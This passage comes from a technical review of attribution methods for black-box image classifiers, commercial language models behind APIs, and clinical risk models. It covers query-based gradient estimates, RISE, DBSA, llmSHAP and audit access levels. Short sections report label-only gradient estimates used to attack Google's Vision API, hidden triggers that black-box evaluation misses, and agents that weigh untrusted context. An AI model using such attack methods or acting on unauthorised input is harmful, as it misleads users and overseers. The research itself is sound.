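| Random directions, $n$ = 100,000 | 100,001 | 0.63 |
| Random directions, $n$ = 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.25 |
| Random directions, $n$ = 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion on a 7 by 7 grid | 50 | Does not estimate the gradient |

The likelihood-ratio estimate leaves out the comparison with the original image. It adds normally distributed noise $z_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and weights each noise pattern by the output:

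$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x + z_j)\, z_j$$

Its average is again the gradient of a smoothed function. SmoothGrad targets the same quantity by averaging true gradients, as Sarpong and Commey note. Less noise means less bias but more variance. From the calculation by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, the variance for input $i$ is approximately

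$$\frac{1}{n}\left( \frac{f(x)^2}{\sigma^2} + \|g\|^2 + g_i^2 \right)$$

If $f(x)$ is 0.9, the first term in the bracket is 81 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 8,100 for $\sigma = 0.01$. Subtracting $f(x)$ from every output takes one extra query, removes this term, and turns the formula back into the random-direction estimate.

### Forward Learning

Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient in saliency methods with the likelihood-ratio estimate, so they can compute plain saliency, SmoothGrad and IG through queries. They checked the estimates against backpropagation. The last column of the table gives the similarity that the small-step formula predicts for random directions.

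| Noisy copies of the image | Reported similarity (%) | Predicted similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| 100,000 | 20.5 | 63.2 |

The shortfall in the last two rows is unsurprising, since the method skips the comparison query and uses a lot of noise. The first two rows are odd, because ten independent noise patterns span so little of a 150,528-dimensional space that no combination of them could average more than 0.8 per cent. The experiment may have used smaller images, or noise that neighbouring pixels share.

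To reduce the variance, Zhang and colleagues add noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle. Similarity rose from 14.8 per cent with rectangles half the size of the image to 38.5 per cent with rectangles a tenth of its size. Their proof that this reduces the variance assumes an equal number of noisy copies per pixel. But a rectangle that covers a tenth of the image reaches each pixel in only a tenth of the queries, so the method needs ten times as many queries to meet that assumption. With the same total number of queries, their formulas show no gain. They don't report how many queries the rectangle experiment used, so the improvement may simply come from using more queries.

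The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. It combined a deletion test with an insertion test. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the most important, and should raise the class probability quickly. RISE, the competing query-only method in the table, hides random parts of the image.

| Method | ResNet-18, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18, insertion (higher is better) | ViT-B, deletion | ViT-B, insertion |
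|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 13.3 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 67.3 |
| Plain gradient, true | 15.7 | 58.2 | 18.3 | 65.2 |
| Plain gradient, estimated | 15.4 | 58.7 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
| IG, true gradients | 11.9 | 62.2 | 15.1 | 70.0 |
| IG, estimated gradients | 10.3 | 64.8 | 14.3 | 72.5 |

The estimates beat the true gradients in all 32 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of the noise. That is plausible, but it means that a better score does not show that an estimate is closer to the true gradient. The noise had a variance of 1.0, so its standard deviation equals the full range of pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and almost a quarter of the range of standardised pixels. The estimates therefore describe how the network responds to large changes, which deletion and insertion also measure.

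The query budgets also differed. RISE used 8,000 masks. The new method used 1,000 noisy copies per gradient, with blocks arranged 3 by 3, and IG used 50 steps. If each step needed its own gradient estimate, one IG map took at least 50,000 queries.

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) introduced GEEX, a method that avoids this multiplication. For every query, GEEX draws a new point on the path from baseline to image, adds noise there, and uses the model's output for both the gradient estimate and the path average. Cai and Wunder gave each query-only method 5,000 queries. The table shows each method's deletion score (higher is better).

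| Method | MNIST (784 inputs) | ImageNet (268,203 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.400 |
| Estimated gradient | 0.883 | 0.381 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.766 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.795 |
| IG, true gradients | 0.943 | 0.881 |

On ImageNet, the estimated gradient did no better than a random order. Variance can't be the only cause, because SmoothGrad with true gradients scored just 0.378. Cai and Wunder attribute the result to saturation, which GEEX and IG avoid by following a path. GEEX still trailed IG on the large images, but the gap narrowed with more queries. The test somewhat favoured GEEX and IG, because it replaced deleted pixels with values from the blurred baseline that both use. With random replacement values, GEEX scored 0.906 and RISE 0.870.

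### Hiding regions instead

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, multiplies the image by random masks $M_j$ that hide some regions and show others. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give its formula as

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x \odot M_j)\, M_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With masks that hide or show each pixel completely, a pixel's value estimates the average output over the masks that show it. Suppose each region is visible in half the masks, and the "tiger cat" probability averages 0.6 when the cat's face is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. The face then scores 0.6. An irrelevant corner scores 0.4, the average over all masks, so only differences within the map mean anything.

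The formula looks much like the likelihood-ratio estimate, since both average random patterns weighted by the output. RISE needs fewer queries because its patterns are coarse. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks, which by default start as 8 by 8 grids. That gives about 62 queries for each of the 64 cells. By comparison, 10,000 noisy images give one query for every 15 pixel values. The coarse patterns also mean that RISE can't resolve anything much smaller than a cell.

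RISE and occlusion also differ from the gradient in that they measure the effect of large changes, so they can pick out the cat's face even when the score is saturated and every derivative is near zero. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) calls perturbation methods closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients because they measure what happens when evidence is kept or removed. That follows only if faithfulness means predicting the effect of removal.

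In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, RISE maps changed less than plain saliency maps when the image changed slightly. RISE's instability scores were 0.33 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer ViT-B/16, while saliency's were 0.77 and 2.69. The benchmark used a fixed random seed, which may understate RISE's instability, because a customer who draws new masks gets a somewhat different map even for an unchanged image.

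Some newer query-only methods search for important regions instead of averaging over random masks. *PhaseWin* (2026) tested this approach on object detectors, using insertion scores. On a standard detection dataset, RISE scored 0.154 with 5,000 model evaluations, and PhaseWin's lower-query setting scored 0.180 with an average of 428. Insertion tests favor methods that search for regions that preserve the output, but the reduction in queries is large enough to matter to anyone who pays per query.

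### Ranking image tokens

Query-based sensitivity estimates have also found a use in making models faster. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, first turns the image into a few hundred vectors called visual tokens. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ZOO-Prune*, rank these tokens by sensitivity and discard most of them. Estimating sensitivity by running the vision encoder again for each change would take 64,000 forward passes for 500 tokens, with 64 random directions per token and two passes per direction. Kim and colleagues instead perturb each token $x_i$ just before the small projection layer $M$ that feeds the language model:

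$$S(i) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left\| \frac{M(x_i + h u_j) - M(x_i - h u_j)}{2h} \right\|$$

The method selects tokens by multiplying this sensitivity, rescaled to between 0 and 1, by a measure of how much each token differs from those already chosen. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 95.2 per cent of its original performance with 64 of its 576 tokens, compared with 94.4 per cent under DivPrune, which selects for diversity alone. LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 95.4 per cent after the method discarded 94.4 per cent of its tokens.

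ZOO-Prune doesn't use backpropagation but still requires access to the model's internals, so an API customer couldn't run it. Its scores also explain individual answers poorly because they measure the response of the projection layer, which doesn't receive the question. A token gets the same sensitivity whether the user asks about the car or the sky. The scores' rank correlation with sensitivities from the full vision encoder was only 0.55 on one dataset and 0.49 on another, though such a rough ranking is evidently good enough for pruning.

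### Gradients from another model

The evidence suggests that a customer who wants a pixel-level map cannot avoid most of these queries by using the gradient of an open classifier with similar accuracy on the same photograph. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the input gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost orthogonal, with cosine similarities close to 0. In *FlyHack* (2026), which compared only six small convolutional networks, the average similarity was −0.08 between networks of the same size trained from different random seeds and 0.03 between networks of different sizes.

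Coarser maps may transfer better. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) compared versions of VGG-16 whose gradients were very dissimilar, and their Grad-CAM maps still highlighted similar regions in a few randomly chosen photographs. But if a photograph shows one obvious object, two networks can both highlight it even if they are otherwise quite different. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used networks to predict how authentic people think an AI-generated image looks, a task with no such object to find. Several architectures predicted the ratings about equally well, yet their attribution maps generally agreed only weakly, even after averaging over ten training runs per architecture. The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking, so the disagreement is not limited to gradient-based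 methods.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in language models. Open models matched closed models more closely in their predictions (median $r^2$ of 0.67) than in their attributions (0.40). Similar answers are therefore weak evidence that a substitute's explanation applies to the model behind the API.

The substitute's gradient may still help in choosing which queries to send. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) combines a biased surrogate gradient with random search to optimise a function whose true gradient is unavailable. For saliency, if the substitute's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the hidden one, matching it would take about 135 random directions on an image with 150,528 inputs. The customer can test the substitute's gradient by moving the image slightly along it and checking whether the API's output changes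 as predicted, so that the final attribution depends on the target model's own outputs.

### When only the top label comes back

Some services return only the name of the most likely class. The output is then a step function of the image, like that of a decision tree, and finite differences taken with a small step are 0 unless the image lies next to a boundary between classes.

Adding noise to the image can restore a gradient, because the probability that the label stays the same changes smoothly with the image. The noise has to be large enough to change the label sometimes. Suppose the classifier returns "tiger cat" whenever a weighted sum of the pixel values exceeds a threshold, and the photograph is four standard deviations of the noise above it. About 3 noisy copies in 100,000 get a different label, so a customer with 10,000 queries will probably see none. If every copy is labelled "tiger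 cat" and the customer codes that as 1 and everything else as 0, the likelihood-ratio formula averages the noise patterns and returns a speckled map unrelated to the classifier. Subtracting the original image's output from each copy's output first gives a blank map, which at least shows that something went wrong. With four times as much noise, 16 per cent of the copies change label and the estimate becomes usable, though for a real network it describes a much more heavily smoothed function.

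Zhang and colleagues use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to grade each returned label instead of marking it only right or wrong. They count the steps in WordNet between the returned label and the correct one, so a change from "tiger cat" to another kind of cat counts for less than a change to "sports car". But the resulting map depends partly on how WordNet's editors arranged the animals, and the classifier may never have used that arrangement.

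They tested label-only gradient estimates on Google's Vision API by using the estimates to try to make the service misclassify 50 altered photographs, with at most 10,000 queries. At the largest permitted distortion, this worked for 41 photographs, compared with 32 for the best rival method, so the labels carried some information about the gradient. However, an attack can succeed with only a rough direction because each new query shows whether the last change helped. A saliency map has no similar feedback to correct its errors.

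Methods that hide regions need less adjustment. Occlusion gives each cell a 1 if covering it changes the label and a 0 if it doesn't, so the whole map may be 0 for a confident classifier. RISE hides many regions at once, so it changes the label more often. Its map shows how often the label stays the same when each part of the photograph is visible.

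## A commercial language model behind an API

Suppose a law firm sends a commercial language model a paragraph about an executive accused of insider trading, asks for advice, and wants to know which words shaped the answer. The provider could compute a gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings, as anyone can for Llama or Qwen. The firm can only edit the paragraph, send it again and compare the answers. Four things make this harder than querying an image classifier:

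- Words can't change by small amounts, so the gradient estimates that work for pixels have no direct equivalent.
- The model samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different ones. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the official reference for one of its APIs, lists a setting for repeatable answers, but the company has deprecated it and does not guarantee identical results.
- Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show customers only summaries of it, according to an article that O'Reilly republished. Part of the prompt's influence passes through this hidden text, which can change from call to call.
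- The reply is text, so the firm needs some way to measure how far one answer differs from another.

### Which providers return log probabilities

A log probability (logprob) would give the firm a number to compare. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), Google's Gemini labels a hesitant restaurant review "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of 98 per cent. "Positive" gets −4.82, or 0.8 per cent.

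Logprobs also greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose the model answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the time after the firm deletes one word. With logprobs, the firm can measure the difference with one query for each prompt. Without them, it would need about 560 answers to each prompt for the difference to be twice its standard error.

OpenAI's reference still lists an option for logprobs, with up to 20 alternatives for each token, and uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example model. But OpenAI warns there that newer reasoning models may not support every option, so the reference doesn't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra returns logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers got some logprobs from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the requests they posted had reasoning switched off. Other GPT-5 models returned an error that reasoning models do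 not support logprobs. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer got logprobs from GPT-5.1 for plain text but an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed format. The reseller EvoLink lists GPT-6 Astra as a model whose reasoning customers cannot switch off. If OpenAI still applies the GPT-5 rule, that model returns no logprobs.

Google introduced logprobs on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong's guide demonstrates them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the customer J_Kvt reported that logprobs still worked with 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return logprobs. It did not mention Gemini 4.

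According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic has never offered logprobs. The article also claims that no GPT-5 model returns them, which the customers' tests contradict, so it is not fully reliable on this subject.

Even where logprobs are available, they cover only the tokens the model generated and a few alternatives. The firm can't submit its own answer and get its probability. If an edit to the prompt changes the answer, the two sets of logprobs describe different texts. With a reasoning model, the logprob of the final answer would also depend on the particular run of hidden reasoning that preceded it. If that run had concluded "yes", the model would give "yes" a probability near 1, however uncertain the outcome was at the start.

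### Replacing words and comparing sets of answers

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) needs no logprobs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, designed it for models that return only text. For each word in the prompt, it works as follows:

1. Replace the word with a few near neighbours, one at a time. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, and "accused" became "alleged", "charged" or "indicted".
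2. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt and a set of answers to each altered prompt.
3. Turn every answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets are, using the energy distance.
5. Test whether a distance this large could be due to chance.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over the neighbours.

If $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the energy distance between $n$ original answers $y$ and $m$ altered answers $y'$ is

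$$E = \frac{2}{nm} \sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b)$$

The energy distance is twice the average distance between the original and altered answers, minus the average distance within each set. Suppose the model gives only two kinds of advice, "settle" and "go to trial", with distance 1 between the two kinds and 0 within each. If a share $p$ of the original answers and a share $q$ of the altered answers recommend settling, the formula reduces to $2(p - q)^2$. If 16 of 20 original answers and 10 of 20 altered answers recommend settling, the energy distance is 0.18.

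For the significance test, DBSA pools the 40 answers, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups of 20, and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. In this example, that happens in about 10 per cent of shuffles, so with 20 samples per group, even a fall from 80 to 50 per cent is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two samples of 20 rarely have identical shares, so a word with no effect would still score about 0.03 on average, and some of the colour on a heatmap is noise.

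A prompt of 50 different tokens with 3 neighbours each and 20 samples takes $50 \times 3 \times 20 = 3{,}000$ calls, plus 20 for the original prompt, or 3,020 in total. Rauba and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, samples the original prompt again for every neighbour, which would take 6,000 calls. They limited answers to 256 tokens, so the 3,020 calls could produce up to about 773,000 output tokens. A reasoning model would also generate hidden reasoning tokens on every call. OpenAI's API used to let customers request several answers in one call, but newer models don't support this.

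Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity like a derivative, as the change in the answers divided by the size of a tiny change to the word. But their procedure does not divide by the size of the change, so a word may score highly just because its synonyms are poor. Averaging the p-values can also hide a real effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33.

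Using synonyms also limits what the score can show. Replacing "accused" with "charged" leaves the accusation in the prompt, so the advice should hardly change. A low score means the wording is unimportant, but the accusation itself may still account for the entire answer. DBSA measures sensitivity, so the firm would have to delete the accusation to measure its contribution.

In the ablations, three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings gave similar results, as did alternatives to the energy distance, and results became more stable with more samples. The word rankings differed greatly between models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, although Rauba and colleagues describe the two as relatively well aligned. The highest correlation, 0.44, was between Mistral-7B and a small model that writes prompts for an image generator. Low correlations could mean that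 the models rely on different words or that the scores are noisy. Running the method twice on the same model would help to distinguish these explanations.

Rauba and colleagues did not benchmark DBSA against other methods, because they consider the task new and see no correct answers to test against. They support its usefulness with a handful of examples. In one, they tested the five highest-scoring words in a note about a patient with heart failure, found none significant, and concluded that the model was stable. But the samples may have been too small to detect an effect. A benchmark also seems possible. Researchers could instruct the model to recommend a settlement only if the defendant's name is Anna, then check whether a method ranks the name near the top.

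### Shapley values when answers are random

The Shapley value measures a feature's contribution, but its usual guarantees assume that the same subset of features always produces the same output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which guarantees still hold when the output varies. In their experiment, GPT-4.1-mini suggests a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and each feature is a whole symptom rather than a single token. The value of a subset is the similarity between the answer for those symptoms and the answer for the full list.

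Completeness is the first property to fail. Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and the values are 0.2 with no symptoms, 0.5 with the cough alone and 1 with both. The Shapley formula uses the value for the fever alone twice, once for the fever's credit and once for the cough's. If the model returns 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second, each symptom gets a credit of 0.45. The credits add up to 0.9, although the value rose by only 0.8.

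Naudot and colleagues can restore completeness by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it. If the stored value is 0.6, the fever gets 0.45 and the cough 0.35. If it is 0.4, the fever gets 0.35 and the cough 0.45. The two scores add up to 0.8 in both cases, but which symptom ranks higher depends on which answer the software stored. They warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is.

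The table shows their results for four variants. Symmetry means that two features with identical effects get identical scores. The sliding window calculates Shapley values for three neighbouring features at a time while keeping all the other features in the prompt.

| Variant | Completeness | Symmetry | Zero for a feature with no effect | Calls for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
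| Shapley value, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Removing one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" entries for new answers describe a guarantee that rarely applies. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes any measured value. When the answers are random, adding even an irrelevant symptom will almost always change some of those values, so in practice it gets a non-zero score. Averaging several answers for each subset reduces this noise but multiplies the number of calls.

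In the experiment with up to ten symptoms, the stored-answer variant was closest to the version that drew new answers every time. Removing one symptom at a time gave the least consistent results. The reference values were random, so the comparison measures agreement between methods rather than accuracy. None of the exact versions could handle the law firm's paragraph word by word, because 50 words have about $10^{15}$ subsets.

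### A surrogate that needs no further queries

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ESCI, a method that moves almost all the queries to a training stage. ESCI explains one sentence of an answer by selecting the prompt sentences that led to it.

It first collects many prompts and answers from the target model and trains an energy-based model on them. An energy-based model assigns a single number, the energy, to a prompt and an answer, and training makes that number low for pairs that belong together. For contrast, the training data include answers by people or other language models, and parts of prompts paired with parts of the wrong answers. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to give each prompt sentence a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. For a target sentence $t$, it minimises

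$$E(\text{kept}, t) - E(\text{dropped}, t) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $E$ now stands for the energy. The kept sentences should fit the target well, the dropped ones should fit it badly, and the last term penalises keeping too many.

Training the surrogate takes 20,000 queries, and later explanations take none. A sentence-level version of LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. However, the surrogate is specific to one model and one kind of task, and it could become outdated if the provider updates the model.

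To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues gave the target models lists of facts and asked for short biographies. They then had each model write two more, one from only the selected facts and one from only the others. The score is how well the first new text supports the target sentence minus how well the second does. The first two columns of scores use a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and the last uses similarity between embeddings.

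| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, implication | Gemma 2 9B, implication | Llama 3.1 8B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 |
| LIME with queries only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 |
| Matching words in facts and answer | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 |

LIME did better than ESCI in every column. A rule that only looks for matching words, without examining the model, also did better than ESCI on similarity. Rezaee and colleagues state that ESCI beats the target model's explanations of itself, which is true for Llama but not for Gemma on the implication measure. The random baseline's scores are probably negative because it keeps only a few random facts, which support the target less than all the rest do. The test therefore seems to depend on how many facts a method keeps as well as which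 ones.

Like ExplainerPFN, ESCI learns from recorded outputs, so it can mistake correlation for influence. If a sentence in the prompt states a well-known fact that the model would have written from memory anyway, ESCI may still credit that sentence. Deleting the sentence and querying the model again would reveal the mistake.

### Retrieved documents and tool results

Many commercial systems add material to the prompt before the model answers, such as retrieved documents, tool results and notes from earlier conversations. A user may care more about which document affected the answer than about which word did, and testing documents takes far fewer calls than testing words. With ten documents, removing each in turn gives 11 prompts including the original, or 220 calls at 20 samples per prompt.

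Dong suggests using an answer's average logprob to measure how well the retrieved text supports it. In Google's demonstration, the average was highest when the retrieved text was relevant. But a model can also assign high probability to an answer it learned in training, so a high average does not show that it used the retrieved text. Comparing the averages with and without that text is a better test.

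Removing one item at a time can miss influence that other items mask. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of agents, which are language models that choose and use tools. The agent had to book baggage, and its prompt contained the customer's current request for two bags and an old preference for four, which it was not supposed to use. Qwen3-4B responded as follows.

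| Context | Bags booked |
|---|---|
| Current request and old preference | 2 |
| Old preference only | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

The old preference looks harmless with the full prompt because the current request overrides it. Its influence appears only when the request is missing. Liao and colleagues found this pattern in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons with four open models. In these cases, the action was right with everything present, wrong after they removed one piece of valid evidence, and right again after they also removed the unauthorised items. They built the tasks to contain conflicting information, so the figure does not estimate how often deployed agents fail.

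Another test varied only whether a label called the source of a competing statement trusted or untrusted. The statement lowered the score for the right action by 2.08 log-odds with the trusted label and by 1.10 with the untrusted one. The models therefore gave the untrusted statement less weight but did not ignore it. An attribution can detect this influence, but someone still has to decide which sources each decision may depend on.

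With eight items per task, Liao and colleagues could also score all 256 subsets and calculate Shapley interactions, which measure the joint effects of groups of items. A simpler measure, the size of the change in score, better predicted which actions would change when the unauthorised items were removed after a piece of valid evidence, with an AUROC of 0.849 compared with 0.813 for the Shapley measure.

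The scores in these tests require the probability of a fixed action, which closed APIs do not provide. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Liao and colleagues instead asked each model whether the context supported a proposed action, and calculated $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$ from the logprobs for the first token of its answer. They then removed the unauthorised items and measured how much this difference changed. If attributions from open models also apply to the GPT models, the difference should change more in the cases where the open models had relied most on unauthorised items.

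For GPT-4o-mini, the average shift was larger in those cases (3.69) than in the others (2.98). For GPT-4o the shifts were 1.41 and 1.45, so the open models' attributions did not help with GPT-4o. Asking whether an action is supported also differs from watching the agent act. Liao and colleagues tried other closed models, but those either rejected the request for logprobs or returned nothing usable.

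### How much access auditors should get

Auditors can negotiate for more access than ordinary customers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each with a matching amount of information about the model's training, testing and safeguards. The last column of the table applies these levels to attribution.

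| Level | Access to the model | Attribution methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the full reasoning or with safety filters off | Replacing or removing text and comparing answers |
| AL2, grey-box | Logprobs, input embeddings, some internal activations, fine-tuning | The same comparisons with far less sampling |
| AL3, white-box | Gradients, all activations, fine-tuning with any objective | Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients |

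They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with much greater capabilities, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining that term. The code also treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

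In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for audits, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They want auditors to have secure access to model internals, in proportion to the confidence the audit is meant to provide.

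Charnock and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient because sampling cannot cover the vast range of possible prompts. A dangerous capability can stay hidden if evaluators never find the prompt that triggers it, and black-box methods have been unreliable at finding hidden triggers. Logprobs would reduce the variance of test results, and activations and gradients would let evaluators attack the model's safeguards more effectively.

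Most of this argument concerns the search for dangerous behaviour. Gradient saliency would not solve the coverage problem by itself, because it also explains only one prompt at a time. Deeper access would help attribution in a more limited way, by replacing thousands of sampled answers with a few exact calculations.

Charnock and colleagues describe several reasons for developers to refuse. Logprobs can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and gradients make it easier to reconstruct the model. An evaluator could leak or misuse a version without safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and may delay a release. The O'Reilly article adds the risk of distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on another model's outputs. Logprobs make each output more useful for this training.

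These are strong reasons not to give gradients to every customer, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a few auditors under contract. Charnock and colleagues point to confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site work, all common in other industries. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside evaluations, but this is evidence only that companies accept the limited access they grant now.

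The provider could also run white-box tools on its own servers and offer them through the API, so that the weights never leave the company. For attribution, it could compute Integrated Gradients and return one score per word, which would reveal much less than the full gradient. The auditor would have to trust the provider's calculation, but could check part of it by deleting the highest-scoring words and sampling new answers.

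## Clinical risk models audited through queries alone

Queries reveal more about a model that takes a short row of numbers and returns an exact prediction than about a commercial language model. To measure how much a language model can learn from such queries, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra query 32 clinical risk models without access to their weights or gradients, then describe each model and list its faults. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, so they knew some of the right answers.

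### The models and the flaws

The data come from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models use 25 inputs per patient, including age, systolic blood pressure, level of consciousness and the hours since the stroke began. Liu and Yang trained the models on patients who joined before April 1995 and kept later patients for testing. Four models predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency at six months. Each set had a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which adds up one curve per input and a few interactions), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. These eight clean models were about equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.789 and 0.794.

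Liu and Yang then made three copies of each clean model $f$, each with a flaw added to the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted risk.

| Flaw | Change to the log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed effect | $-2\,\big(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$ | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk |
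| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut-off | +1.0 for systolic pressure above 159 |

In the second row, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with one risk factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness originally added 0.8 to the log-odds, it now subtracts 0.8. For scale, adding 1.0 to the log-odds raises a risk of 21.5 per cent, the death rate among the later patients, to 42.7 per cent.

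GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. Its only tool ran calculations it wrote, which could include getting the audited model's log-odds for any patients it invented. GPT-6 Astra never saw a real patient's record. It had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt described the three kinds of problem but did not mention planted flaws. A run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, and each call could score a whole table of invented patients.

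### What the surrogate contains

The surrogate is a formula for the log-odds at any input:

$$g(x) = c + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_m \gamma_m \max(0,\, x_{j_m} - k_m) + \sum_{j<l} \eta_{jl}\, x_j x_l$$

The first sum gives each input a constant slope. Each term in the second sum, called a hinge, changes the slope of one input above a knot $k_m$. The last sum contains interactions between pairs of inputs.

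Two hinges can represent a step. For the blood-pressure flaw in the table, the terms

$$\max(0,\, \text{pressure} - 159) - \max(0,\, \text{pressure} - 160)$$

add nothing up to 159 and exactly 1.0 from 160 upwards. A reader of the formula can see where the step is and how large it is. By contrast, the step adds nothing to the gradient for a patient with a pressure of 170. A Shapley value with a baseline of 150 would credit the pressure with the extra 1.0, but a steady rise of 0.05 per unit would earn the same credit. A user could plot the attributions of many patients against their blood pressure and look for a jump, but that amounts to building a description of the whole model.

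The formula can also show where an effect changes direction. Suppose drowsiness has a coefficient of 1.2 and its product with age has a coefficient of −0.015. The effect of drowsiness is then $1.2 - 0.015 \times \text{age}$, which is positive for patients under 80 and negative for patients over 80. Attributions show a reversed effect only in the patients it affects. One planted flaw reversed the effect of unconsciousness and changed the predictions for 1 per cent of patients. With a conscious patient as the baseline, the other 99 per cent would get an attribution of 0 for unconsciousness.

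Liu and Yang compared the surrogates with the audited models on the later patients' inputs. They measured agreement with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. For comparison, an analyst's surrogate, a fixed formula with 42 terms, was fitted to each model's predictions for the training patients.

| Audited model | $R^2$, GPT-6 Astra | $R^2$, analyst |
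|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

The boosted trees were easier to describe than the neural networks, although only the networks have a useful gradient. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, and GPT-6 Astra could choose the terms to suit each model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would beat an automatic fit with the same freedom. A formula with 128 terms is too long for a doctor to take in, though a program can easily search it.

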